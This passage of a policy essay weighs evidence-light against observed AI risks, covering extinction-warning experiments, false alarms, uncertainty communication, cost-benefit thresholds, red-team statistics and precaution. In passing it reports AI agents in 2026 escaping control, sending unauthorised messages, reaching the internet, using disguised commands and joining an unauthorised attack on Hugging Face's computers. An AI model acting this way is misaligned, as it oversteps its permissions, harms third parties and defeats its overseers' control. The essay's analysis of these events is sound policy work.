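California and New York passed their frontier AI laws in 2025, before any of these break-ins, based on expert argument and laboratory tests. The break-ins led mainly to investigations, lawsuits and a voluntary accord. Late in 2026, Senator Maggie Hassan, a Democrat, was still urging Congress to legislate. Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026) reports that she based her appeal on a government test in which four popular chatbots helped plan terrorist attacks.

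The new laws also fit the break-ins poorly. Nobody was hurt, so SB 53 did not require a report on the loss of control itself, though the agents' disguised commands might have triggered its rule on deceptive models. California sued OpenAI under older state laws on public nuisance and unfair competition.

Some politicians think the response could easily go too far. Senators at the September hearing disagreed about whether slowing AI development would give China the lead, and Trump has promised never to "stifle" AI. Safety filters intended to stop attackers can also slow down victims, as happened at Hugging Face. When its staff tried to analyse the attack, the filters on closed AI models blocked them, and they had to use an open model instead, co-founder Thomas Wolf said in ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*.

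Critics who want a stronger response point out that OpenAI still decides how much to test, disclose and pause. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a campaign group, has asked a California court to bar the company and its agents from entering other people's computers without permission. OpenAI says the suit is "completely without merit". The evidence from July supports compulsory monitoring and incident reports better than a long halt to development, because OpenAI already had monitors that it believes would have caught the agents in time. A pause is easier to justify while a company installs such protections, or if agents keep escaping afterwards, as one did in September.

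According to The Decoder, METR has also proposed more thorough investigations, in which outside investigators would trace misbehaviour to its causes in training and check whether the company's remedies would work. This could take weeks or months. The investigators would also ask whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The answer would be better evidence about the risk of catastrophe than any count of break-ins, but the agreement with OpenAI excluded that question from the July investigation.

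## What warnings about AI do to the people who hear them

The break-ins of 2026 gave people who warn about AI real events to cite. Before then, they relied mainly on arguments about the future, and critics accused them of distracting from the people AI was already harming. This distraction argument is a claim about cause and effect, so researchers can test it. They can also test which warnings make people want to act, and how false alarms and admissions of uncertainty affect trust.

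### Whether talk of extinction hides present harms

In June 2023, a month after AI researchers and executives signed the statement on the risk of extinction, *Nature*'s editors told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) recounts that the editors called warnings about existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival, "fearmongering narratives". They also argued that the idea of an all-powerful machine helps technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulating them.

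Other critics describe how the distraction might happen. In Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Blake Richards and three colleagues argue that people and institutions have limited attention and take cues from one another about where to direct it. BMJ's *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024) argues that privacy breaches and misinformation look trivial next to annihilation. Oxford Internet Institute's *No need to wait for the future* objects on moral grounds that a focus on imagined long-term risks "does a disservice" to people whom AI affects today.

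Price replied that people can care about both kinds of risk. Governments have to regulate both, and decisions about today's systems may limit later choices. Brauner and Chan argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that dealing with current problems could help prevent extinction, and Richards and his colleagues thought it would reduce longer-term dangers. The two sides therefore agree on this point, but disagree about whether talk of extinction helps or hinders work on present harms.

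Psychology offers some support for each side. If attention is limited, one worry should displace another. But people tend to judge a technology by their general feeling about it, so a frightening headline about extinction could make them more worried about biased software too.

### Three experiments with headlines

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested these predictions in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The experiments took place in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part in more than one.

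In each experiment, one group read five headlines with short opening texts about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing style the same across groups.

In February, participants rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. This question mixed up how likely an outcome was with how bad it would be, so in May participants rated separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. In June, participants answered all three questions.

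The headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe. The increase was 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. The table shows how the same headlines affected people's views of immediate harms.

| Question about immediate harms | Experiment | Change in rating | Statistically significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can AI cause them? (1–5) | February | +0.18 | Yes |
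| Can AI cause them? (1–5) | June | +0.12 | No |
| Can AI cause them? (1–10) | June | +0.14 | No |
| How likely are they? (1–10) | May | +0.36 | No |
| How likely are they? (1–10) | June | +0.07 | No |
| How big would the impact be? (1–10) | May | −0.42 | Just short (p = 0.051) |
| How big would the impact be? (1–10) | June | +0.11 | No |

The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses. At the usual 5% standard, three or four would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect, so the researchers required stronger evidence from each test.

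Six of the seven changes are increases, whereas distraction would produce decreases. The exception is a fall of 0.42 in May, when people rated the impact of present harms lower after reading about annihilation. That fits the BMJ essay's argument, but it did not reappear in the larger June experiment. The simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale, so any contrast effect is probably small. The paper's title claims somewhat more than this, because failing to find a consistent effect does not prove that there is none. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks "is not automatically occurring at the expense of" attention to present ones.

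The results also don't firmly support the idea that the two concerns reinforce each other. Only the February increase passed the corrected test, and it came from the question that the researchers later found ambiguous.

Participants in June thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, regardless of what they had read. But they rated the impact of the two as roughly equal, which is odd if they took the question literally, since the end of humanity would be far worse than biased software. Some may have given both a high score because the scale stopped at ten, in which case the impact question is a poor way to detect a difference between them.

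### Legislators, funders and newspapers

The experiments could not test the most important version of the distraction argument, which is about institutions. Survey participants can give every danger the highest rating, but a legislature has limited time and a foundation has a fixed budget. Participants also read a few headlines once, whereas a minister may hear the same warning for years.

The available evidence suggests that warnings about speculative AI dangers have distracted governments little, if at all, from other harms. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued five months after the extinction statement, covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as more speculative dangers. In autumn 2025 California's governor approved laws on both catastrophic risk and companion chatbots.

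The British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 fits the distraction argument better. Three of its four discussions of risk dealt with subjects related to existential danger, and only one covered harms to democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers said other national and international bodies were already working on those harms. That division of labour is reasonable only if ministers give those bodies comparable attention.

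Funding for work on AI's present harms did not collapse. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, at the height of the argument over extinction warnings, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, which raised the annual amount from about $114,000 to $443,000. However, the foundation may have decided on the second grant months earlier, and the grant might have been larger if nobody had talked about extinction.

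Warnings that AI could cause extinction do not seem to have captivated newspaper readers. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) found that few people searched the internet for "AI extinction" even after the 2023 statement. Searches for "AI regulation" also stayed near zero until August 2025, when the press reported on suicides after conversations with chatbots.

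In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that stories about AI's future narrow the policies that governments consider. They analysed three texts, one each from an institute that warns of extinction, an investor who wants faster development, and an institute that studies present harms. They show what each writer wants from governments but don't measure whether governments listened.

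Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who had made the distraction argument himself, changed his mind more than a year before Hoes and Gilardi's paper appeared. When it did, he said he had been wrong. He thought campaigners on the two kinds of risk had often benefited from each other's work since 2023, although they were generally unwilling to cooperate. This is one informed observer's judgement, and nobody can see what would have happened without the extinction warnings.

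### Which warnings make people want to act

Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to know which messages would lead people to act on AI, such as by signing a petition or contacting a representative. In October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 Americans about 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

Each participant answered 15 questions. Each question showed four messages chosen at random, and the participant picked the most and least compelling. A participant therefore saw each of the 18 messages about three times (15 × 4 ÷ 18 ≈ 3.3), alongside different ones. Survey researchers like this method because it forces people to choose, whereas a rating scale lets them call everything important.

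Messages about jobs did best on average. Messages about children came second, and their wording made little difference. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. Messages about existential risk did worst overall and came last or second to last in most groups, although 18- to 24-year-olds ranked them fourth of six.

The researchers work on public mobilisation at organisations including the Seismic Foundation and the Centre for Future Generations, and they want voters to demand stricter AI policy. They also take the risk of extinction seriously, so they had no obvious reason to want that theme to fail, which if anything makes the result more credible.

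However, this result only ranks the themes. None was compared with hearing no message, so even the least compelling theme may persuade people. Participants also said what would move them but weren't asked to act on it. In focus groups, people who worried about losing their jobs rarely connected the worry to politics, and many thought it was up to them to retrain. Three messages per theme are also a small sample of what a campaigner could say. One unpopular message, about a chatbot that worked well as a therapist until the user began to doubt what was real, pulled down the mental health average.

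Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the failure of extinction messages partly to people's reluctance to think about their own deaths. The survey did not test this explanation, and the moderate success of messages about weapons of mass destruction is some evidence against it. They also suggest that people respond to dangers they can relate to their own lives, which fits the results better.

One study shows that longer warnings can change opinions. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) questioned 815 Americans before and after they read a packet of articles. They mainly tested whether describing AI as if it were human, for example by saying it "thinks", affects readers. For the 718 participants who read neutral explanations with or without such language, the wording made little or no difference.

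The other 97 participants read extracts from three published articles about catastrophic risks from AI. The extracts changed their views substantially. The comparison is less rigorous than Hoes and Gilardi's, because participants who had read such one-sided material could probably guess what the researchers expected. Participants also had to pass a reading test, so the results include only people who paid attention, and most people who see a warning online do not. Hou and colleagues included this group only to check that a single session could change opinions, and did not test whether the change lasted.

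These studies are compatible if warnings about extinction change people's beliefs more than their actions. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which around 60% of respondents are concerned about losing control of AI, yet no mass movement has formed to prevent it.

They advise campaigners to talk about jobs and children instead, and to use vivid cases "regardless of how common they may be". This amounts to deliberately starting an availability cascade. It also reverses the distraction argument, because campaigners would be using observed harms to build support for action on evidence-light risks. Support for action on the observed harms may not carry over to those risks. A parent who demands safer chatbots for teenagers has not asked for limits on AI agents, and may feel misled if such limits turn out to be the campaign's main aim.

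### Whether false alarms make people stop listening

If people heed a warning and nothing happens, they may ignore the next one. Some of the best evidence on this comes from tornado forecasting in the United States, where warnings are frequent and people soon learn whether they were right. About three in four tornado warnings there are false alarms.

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared deaths and injuries from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas where a larger or smaller share of warnings had been false, holding other factors constant. Where the share was one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between areas), a tornado killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more.

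Earlier warnings also save lives, but forecasters who warn more readily give more false alarms. Simmons and Sutter estimated that the extra false alarms raise casualties about as much as the earlier warnings reduce them, so the weather service would have to make better forecasts to save lives, not simply warn more or less often.

Surveys mostly contradict the idea that false alarms make people complacent. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed more than 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States in 2016 and matched their answers to local warning records. The actual share of false alarms in a county did not predict whether residents said they had taken protective action. People who believed false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to say they had.

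The two methods have different weaknesses. Lim and colleagues relied on people's memories of what they had done. Their counties also differed little in how often warnings were false, since nearly 88% of warnings in the average participant's county were false, and about 30% of participants lived where every warning had been false. Simmons and Sutter counted actual deaths, but areas with many false alarms may differ in some other way that makes tornadoes deadlier. Other studies that Lim and colleagues review also had mixed results. In one, Ripberger and colleagues found that both false alarms and tornadoes that arrived without a warning lowered trust in the weather service.

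Lim and colleagues also found that residents' impressions of how often warnings were false had no correlation with the actual record. People who warn about AI should not expect the public to judge their record accurately. That would be much harder than with tornadoes, because a tornado warning can be checked within the hour, while a prediction of catastrophe within 20 years can't be proved false for 20 years. In the meantime, a dramatic announcement may feel like a false alarm to anyone who notices no change in daily life, even if the danger is real. And because many groups warn about AI, one group's exaggeration may damage the credibility of others.

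### Whether admitting uncertainty lowers trust

Experts sometimes hide their doubts for fear of looking incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this fear in four online experiments with 4,249 people and a field experiment on the BBC News website.

In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only a number, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others saw the same number with a range, "minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000". The rest read that there was some uncertainty and that the number "could be somewhat higher or lower".

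Average trust in the number was 4.52 when uncertainty wasn't mentioned, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the vague sentence. The small drop with the range could have been due to chance, but the drop with the vague sentence was almost five times as large. The vague sentence also reduced trust in the people who wrote the report, though not when the researchers repeated the test.

*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) found much the same with COVID-19 figures and 10,519 people. Giving a range lowered trust in the number slightly or not at all, and did not affect trust in its source. Individuals react differently, however. According to *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review of earlier work, ranges made officials seem honest and competent to 25–49% of participants and dishonest or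 incompetent to 8–20%.

These experiments mostly concerned present facts with fairly narrow ranges. The unemployment range was only about 5% either side of the central figure, while estimates of AI risks can differ a hundredfold, and nobody knows whether people would tolerate a range that wide. A Canadian study closer to the situation with AI described an invented microbe in tap water whose danger experts had not agreed on. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* reports that people trusted the government marginally more when it called the microbe a potential risk and recommended precautions. Officials can therefore probably admit that a risk is evidence-light and still ask people to act on it.

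### A practice for communicators

These findings suggest four habits for people who warn about AI and for people who dismiss such warnings:

- Name the kind of evidence, such as a theory, a laboratory test, a near miss or a measured rate.
- Give a range in numbers, or say plainly that the data are too poor for one.
- Say what finding would raise or lower the estimate.
- Never present a test result as an incident.

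The experiments on trust directly support only the advice about ranges. The other advice is meant to keep speakers from raising false alarms. If listeners learn that a reported "attack" took place in a simulation, they will find the next report of a real one harder to believe. A speaker who has said in advance what would change the estimate can also revise it later without seeming to have been caught in a mistake.

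Consider an overstated claim: "Chatbots are teaching amateurs to make biological weapons." The randomised trial from 2025 supports something more like this:

There is no public record of a biological attack carried out with AI's help. In a laboratory trial, novices with chatbots were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task as novices with only the internet, but the true figure could be from 0.7 to 2.6. Newer models may help more, though a larger trial with current models could move the estimate in either direction.

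A dismissive claim needs the same treatment: "AI escaping human control is science fiction."

No AI system has caused a catastrophe by escaping human control, and the argument that one could rests on theory and laboratory tests. But in July 2026 about 700 AI agents took part in an unauthorised attack on another company's computers. Nobody has the data to estimate reliably how likely something much worse is. There would be reason to think it more likely if agents resisted being shut down outside a test, and less likely if they kept to their limits in many realistic tests when they had no sign that anyone was watching.

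The first speaker may still want strict filters because a pandemic would be so terrible, and the second may still think other problems are more urgent. But the new versions are much longer, and nobody has tested whether people would finish them. When there is room for only a headline, the kind of evidence is the most important thing to keep. "Lab trial leaves chatbots' help to novices unclear" fits in the same space as the claim about amateurs and biological weapons.

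## Rules for weighing the two kinds of risk

Even with an honest account of a risk, officials must still decide whether the risk justifies spending money or restricting what people do. Economists compare the cost of a measure with the loss it would prevent on average. They use the same method for observed and evidence-light risks, but several of the numbers are guesses when the risk is evidence-light.

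### When a measure is worth its cost

Suppose a disaster would cause a loss L and has a probability p of happening if nobody acts. A measure costs C and averts a share e of the loss. It saves p × e × L on average, so it is worth taking if:

p > C ÷ (e × L)

If the measure costs 1 and averts half of a loss of 100, the threshold is 1 ÷ (0.5 × 100), or 2%. The cost and the loss must be in the same unit, such as billions of dollars or thousands of lives.

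To apply this rule, an official only needs to know whether p is above 2%. Two advisers who put p at 5% and 30% should support the same measure, even though they disagree a great deal about the danger.

Most arguments about AI risk are about p, though e affects the threshold just as much. If a law averted 5% of the loss instead of 50% because developers could move abroad, the threshold would rise from 2% to 20%. The cost includes both money and any harm the measure does, such as when a safety filter delays medical research.

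Under the rule, a loss of 100 is 100 times as bad as a loss of 1. Many people would give extra weight to a loss from which a society could never recover, which would lower the threshold. Whether to add that weight is a value judgement that more evidence can't settle.

### Whether to wait for better evidence

Now suppose nobody knows p, but it is equally likely to be 1% or 10%. The average is 5.5%, which is above the threshold. Acting now averts an expected loss of 0.055 × 0.5 × 100 = 2.75 and costs 1, so its expected net benefit is 1.75.

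An official who could learn p before deciding would do better on average. If p were 1%, the measure would avert only 0.5 at a cost of 1, so the official would skip it and gain nothing. If p were 10%, the measure would avert 5, for a gain of 4. The average gain is 2.0, compared with 1.75 from adopting the measure without learning p. Learning p is therefore worth 0.25, and a study that costs more than that is not worth buying.

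Waiting usually has a downside too, because the disaster may strike during the study or the measure may work less well later. If delay loses a share d of the protection, the gain in the 10% case falls to 5 × (1 − d) − 1, and the average falls to 2 − 2.5d. Waiting is then better than acting now only if d is less than a tenth.

*AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, uses the example of the asteroid YR4. In early 2025, astronomers put the chance that it would hit Earth in 2032 at about 2%. They had time to wait for more evidence because the possible impact was seven years away, and further observations soon all but ruled it out. AI researchers rarely have that much time. Companies had replaced most of the models in the trial of chatbots and laboratory novices by the time it produced results.

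To be useful, a study also has to be reliable enough to change the decision. Suppose it picks the right one of the two answers 80% of the time. After a reassuring result, there would still be a 20% chance that p was 10%, so the average would be 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 1% = 2.8%. That is above the threshold, so the official would act whatever the study found. A reassuring result would change the decision only if the study were right at least 89% of the time, approximately.

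### Mistakes that nobody can undo

Economists have studied irreversible choices for decades, mostly about investments and the environment. *Metis AI* (2026) summarises two classic works. Arrow and Fisher showed in 1974 that when a decision is irreversible and its consequences are uncertain, keeping the ability to choose differently later has value. In 1994, Dixit and Pindyck compared making an irreversible commitment to exercising a financial option, and concluded that such a commitment should meet a higher threshold.

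This is often a good argument against a premature law, but only to the extent that the law is hard to undo. Suppose a government passes the law now and, if p proves to be 1%, repeals it and recovers 90% of the cost. It gains 4 in the bad case and loses 0.1 in the good one, for an average gain of 1.95. The table compares the strategies.

| Strategy | Average net benefit |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 |
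| Act now and keep the measure | 1.75 |
| Learn p first, at no cost | 2.00 |
| Learn p first, while delay forfeits 5% of the protection | 1.88 |
| Learn p first, while delay forfeits 20% of the protection | 1.50 |
| Act now, and repeal the measure if p proves low | 1.95 |

With a measure that is this easy to reverse, waiting is the better choice only if it forfeits less than 2% of the protection.

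Harm can also be irreversible, as when people have already copied a dangerous open model, which favours acting early. If delay loses 80% of a measure's protection, the harm it prevents only equals its cost even when p is 10%, so waiting has no value. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) analyses the same trade-off for climate change. Waiting can be best if scientists learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, but slow learning and fast tipping points favour early action. AI capabilities have changed faster than researchers could measure their effects, so AI is closer to the second case, at least where the harm would be permanent.

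People also learn different things by acting than by waiting. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) distinguishes learning by using a technology more widely from learning as time passes. Wider use can spread a dangerous technology irreversibly, while waiting delays a technology's benefits. A small trial is a compromise between the two. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models how companies should adopt AI, finds that uncertainty can justify either waiting or spending a little to learn before committing fully. A government could similarly let a company offer a powerful model to a few hundred vetted users before a general release. But the trial would be worthwhile only if a bad result could still stop the release.

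### What a clean record proves

Companies often support a claim of safety with a record of tests in which nothing went wrong. By the rule of three, if something has not happened in n independent trials, we can be 95% confident that its true rate is no higher than about 3 ÷ n. With 300 trials the limit is about 1%, because something with a true rate of 1% would have only about a 5% chance of not happening in any of them (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Drug companies use this rule for side effects that never appeared in their trials, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

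*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) examines eight sets of prompts that researchers use to provoke harmful answers. Seven are large enough to show that a model gives harmful answers less than 1% of the time, but none can show a rate below 0.1%. That would take about 3,000 prompts without a harmful answer, and the largest set has 2,100. A model that gives harmful answers 0.1% of the time would have a 73% chance of getting through one popular set of 313 prompts without giving any.

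*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) points out that the expected number of failures is the failure rate multiplied by the number of uses. Even a rate of 0.1% would produce about 1,000 harmful answers in a million conversations. The number also depends on how failure is defined, for example whether it includes answering a dangerous question harmlessly instead of refusing.

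The limit applies only to systems and situations like those in the trials. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) reports no false positives among 20 components, but calculates that the true rate could be as high as 13.9% and warns that this limit is not guaranteed for other kinds of component. A new AI model, or an old one with new tools, is likewise outside the sample of earlier trials. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal notes that a projection from deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a tiny chance of extinction, but that this estimate would apply only to current technology.

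The trials also have to be independent. Three hundred rewordings of one question provide little more evidence than a single trial, and hundreds of agents that share tips on a message board don't fail independently either. Somebody also has to look for the harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells reviewers of medical studies to ask how thorough the search for side effects was, how many patients took part and for how long. Near misses count against a safety record even when nobody was hurt.

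Some researchers are trying to measure what tests have missed. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) proposes a rule for when a developer may stop testing, based on the chance that the next test would reveal a new type of failure. Estimating this chance is more useful than counting failures, because a developer can fix the types it knows about. But the estimate applies only to situations that resemble the tests.

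A few cases can be convincing evidence of a cause if the harm is otherwise almost unknown. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* describes three chemicals that regulators restricted promptly after four to seven cases of very rare cancers or reduced sperm counts. A few cases of a common harm, such as suicide, are much weaker evidence of a cause.

### When the estimated risk is tiny

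Testing can't show that a catastrophe is extremely unlikely. By the rule of three, it would take about three million trials without a catastrophe to show, with 95% confidence, that the chance per trial is below one in a million. Any such claim must therefore rest on an argument, which may be wrong.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out what follows, using the fear that particle colliders might destroy the Earth as their test case. Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is:

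P(X) = P(X if A) × P(A) + P(X if not A) × P(not A)

Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it does. The chance of catastrophe from a flawed argument is then one in a million, compared with the report's estimate of one in a billion. If a billion lives are at stake, the expected number of deaths rises from one to about 1,000.

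Serious flaws are probably at least that common. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every paper got as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. Errors can arise in the background theory, in the model built on it or in the calculation. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one team's software used imperial units and another's used metric ones.

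A flaw could mean that the true risk is either higher or lower than the estimate, but an estimate already close to zero leaves almost no room for the risk to be lower. The same reasoning reduces estimates close to 100%, so people who feel certain of disaster should also be less certain. It hardly affects estimates of a few per cent, which are more typical of forecasts about AI. A second, independent argument for safety helps, because both arguments would have to fail.

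The result depends heavily on the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails, which nobody can measure. If that chance were one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the total would be only two in a billion. The method is therefore better at exposing false precision than at producing a new estimate.

### Whether anyone can know the probability

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to any use of such probabilities. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from records of similar drivers. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have counted thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. Human extinction caused by AI has no similar cases to count and no reliable theory, so Narayanan and Kapoor regard forecasts of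 it as guesses. The share of past technology warnings that proved true can't substitute for either, because it doesn't measure how often a hazard leads to disaster.

The guesses also differ widely. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records on other questions) estimated the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 and tried to persuade one another.

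| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Almost 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

A good forecasting record doesn't show whose risk estimate to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. With one common scoring method, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the more accurate forecaster would have the better score. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that estimates of AI risk are too high, partly because people who already worry about AI are more likely to take up AI safety or forecasting.

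These are good reasons to distrust any single number, but we can often apply the threshold rule without one. A measure with a threshold of 0.2% would pass on the estimates of at least three-quarters of the AI experts and more than half the superforecasters. One with a threshold of 2% would pass on the estimates of more than half the experts but fewer than a quarter of the superforecasters. Unreliable probabilities are therefore a much bigger problem for expensive measures than for cheap ones.

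A government that refuses to use probabilities still makes an implicit judgment about them. If it rejects a measure with a 2% threshold because the danger seems too remote, it is acting as if p were below 2%. In a comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil, a reader named Aryeh Englander asked how anyone can be confident that restrictions would increase the risk if the forecasts are worthless. He added that the uncertainty doesn't show that restrictions are right either.

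In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), the law professor Matthew Tokson argues that forecasters can divide extinction into parts that have partial precedents, such as earlier AI systems that pursued the wrong goal and species that died out because of more capable ones. They can then multiply the probabilities of the parts. This makes the reasoning easier to check, but it can also widen the uncertainty. If each of three parts has a probability between 10% and 50%, the product is between 0.1% and 12.5%.

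Narayanan and Kapoor also object that a state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and better forecasts might not resolve this objection. Tokson replies that this principle would invalidate a great many existing laws. He is probably right if the principle applies to every rule, but it is a fair reason to ask for better evidence before a ban than before a reporting requirement.

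Some people fear AI more than Narayanan and Kapoor do but sympathise with their caution. A 2026 post from the blog Planned Obsolescence warns that governments that relaxed their standards of evidence would be more likely to ban vaccines than to pass careful AI laws. But it argues that normal scientific standards may be too slow for AI. A 2025 trial by METR found that AI tools slowed programmers down slightly. When METR tried to test newer tools, the study broke down because participants didn't want to work without them.

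### Hidden assumptions

A probability can also hide the assumptions behind it. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers about existential risk from AI. Many calculated dates or probabilities, but almost none discussed the chips, energy, investment or politics that the predicted systems would depend on. Several assumed that more capable machines would become conscious. Bareis and colleagues argue that numbers make such work seem more precise and authoritative than it is.

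This criticism is useful because readers can ask a forecaster to list the conditions that have to hold and say which are already true. Forecasters who put the risk near zero should have to do the same, since they also make assumptions about investment, chips and how companies will behave.

The review is weaker as a judgement on the danger itself. Bareis and colleagues searched for papers in September 2024, before much of the laboratory evidence was published and before any of the 2026 break-ins, and they left out the blogs and reports where much of this debate takes place. They also make the distraction argument, which the experiments with headlines did not support for public concern.

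### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor instead propose resilience, the capacity of a society to withstand harm and recover from it. The measures they favour include defences against cyberattacks, early warning systems, whistleblower protection and better screening of synthetic DNA orders. They call many of these "no regret" policies because the measures would help however AI develops.

Such policies are easier to justify under the threshold rule. If a measure also brings a benefit b that doesn't depend on the feared disaster, the threshold falls to (C − b) ÷ (e × L). For example, screening DNA orders can stop a dangerous customer who never used a chatbot. If that benefit were worth 0.6 in the earlier example, the threshold would fall from 2% to 0.8%. If it were worth 1 or more, screening would be justified even if the risk from AI were zero.

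Narayanan and Kapoor contrast resilience with nonproliferation, which tries to keep powerful AI in few hands. Their 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, argues that nonproliferation fails all at once if somebody finds a cheaper way to train a model. They also think it can delay the spread of a capability by a few months at most, because open models are only months behind the leading ones. They accept that even a few months could be valuable if defenders used them to repair their systems.

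They acknowledge a weakness in their proposal, which is that resilience requires unglamorous work from many agencies, companies and local bodies, and the US government has done little of it. A restriction on a few companies is easier to enact. Some resilience measures could also backfire. For example, the spread of open models helps defenders if AI stays controllable, but could make a superintelligent system harder to contain. Resilience also would not help if a disaster left no survivors.

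Their argument also assumes that companies will stop systems that misbehave. In 2025 they wrote that a robot that broke the law to fetch paperclips would be shut down and redesigned immediately. OpenAI's staff noticed unauthorised messages and internet access in May 2026, but the tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face were still running in July.

Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, recommend a similar course for governments that don't yet know what to regulate. They want officials to build expertise, gain powers to collect information and write definitions that they can update quickly. Much of this is process regulation, which would help governments act faster later and so lose less protection by waiting. But they also claim that "virtually anything" that slightly improves the odds of a good outcome is worth its cost. That can't be right, because governments can't pay for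 every such measure.

### Precaution

The precautionary principle is the best-known rule for acting without proof. The 1992 Rio Declaration says that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The EU's treaty makes the principle a basis of its environmental policy. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that international law already requires governments to apply the principle to the risk of extinction from AI.

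The Rio version of the principle mainly rules out using scientific uncertainty as an excuse for inaction, which is compatible with the threshold rule. Stronger versions prohibit an activity until someone shows that it is safe. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly everything. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could proceed safely, and strong public support. Scientists might never reach that consensus, because it is so hard to prove that something is harmless.

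Cass Sunstein, the legal scholar who named probability neglect, made the best-known criticism of strong precaution in *Laws of Fear* (2005). Regulation and inaction both create risks, so a principle that forbids any course with a risk of serious harm forbids every course, including doing nothing. A ban on superintelligence might prevent a catastrophe, but it might also prevent medical advances or let a less careful country take the lead. Sunstein argued that people seem to get clear advice from the principle only because they ignore some of the dangers.

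Tokson's version is meant to avoid this by choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule called maximin. The rule works when one danger is clearly the worst and the remedy is cheap, but it helps little when each side can describe a catastrophe that the other's policy might cause.

The European Environment Agency defends a more flexible principle, in which the strength of evidence needed depends on the case and officials weigh the pros and cons of both action and inaction. This answers Sunstein's objection, but it makes the principle close to the threshold rule, and officials must still estimate probabilities.

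### Conditional commitments

A conditional commitment postpones a measure until a stated finding appears. In the earlier example, a government or company would decide in advance which test result would put p above 2%, and prepare the measure so it could act at once. It would get most of the benefit of waiting, and delay would reduce protection less.

Anthropic's precaution with Claude Opus 4 shows the strength and the weakness of this approach. The company had set the condition for stronger safeguards in advance, so it could act without waiting for proof or a new law. But it also ran most of the tests and judged the results itself.

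Competition can weaken such promises too. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy that links its test results to safeguards, and said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protections. This makes OpenAI's commitment depend on its least careful competitor, though it may be realistic. SB 53 would not prevent this, because developers can rewrite their frameworks.

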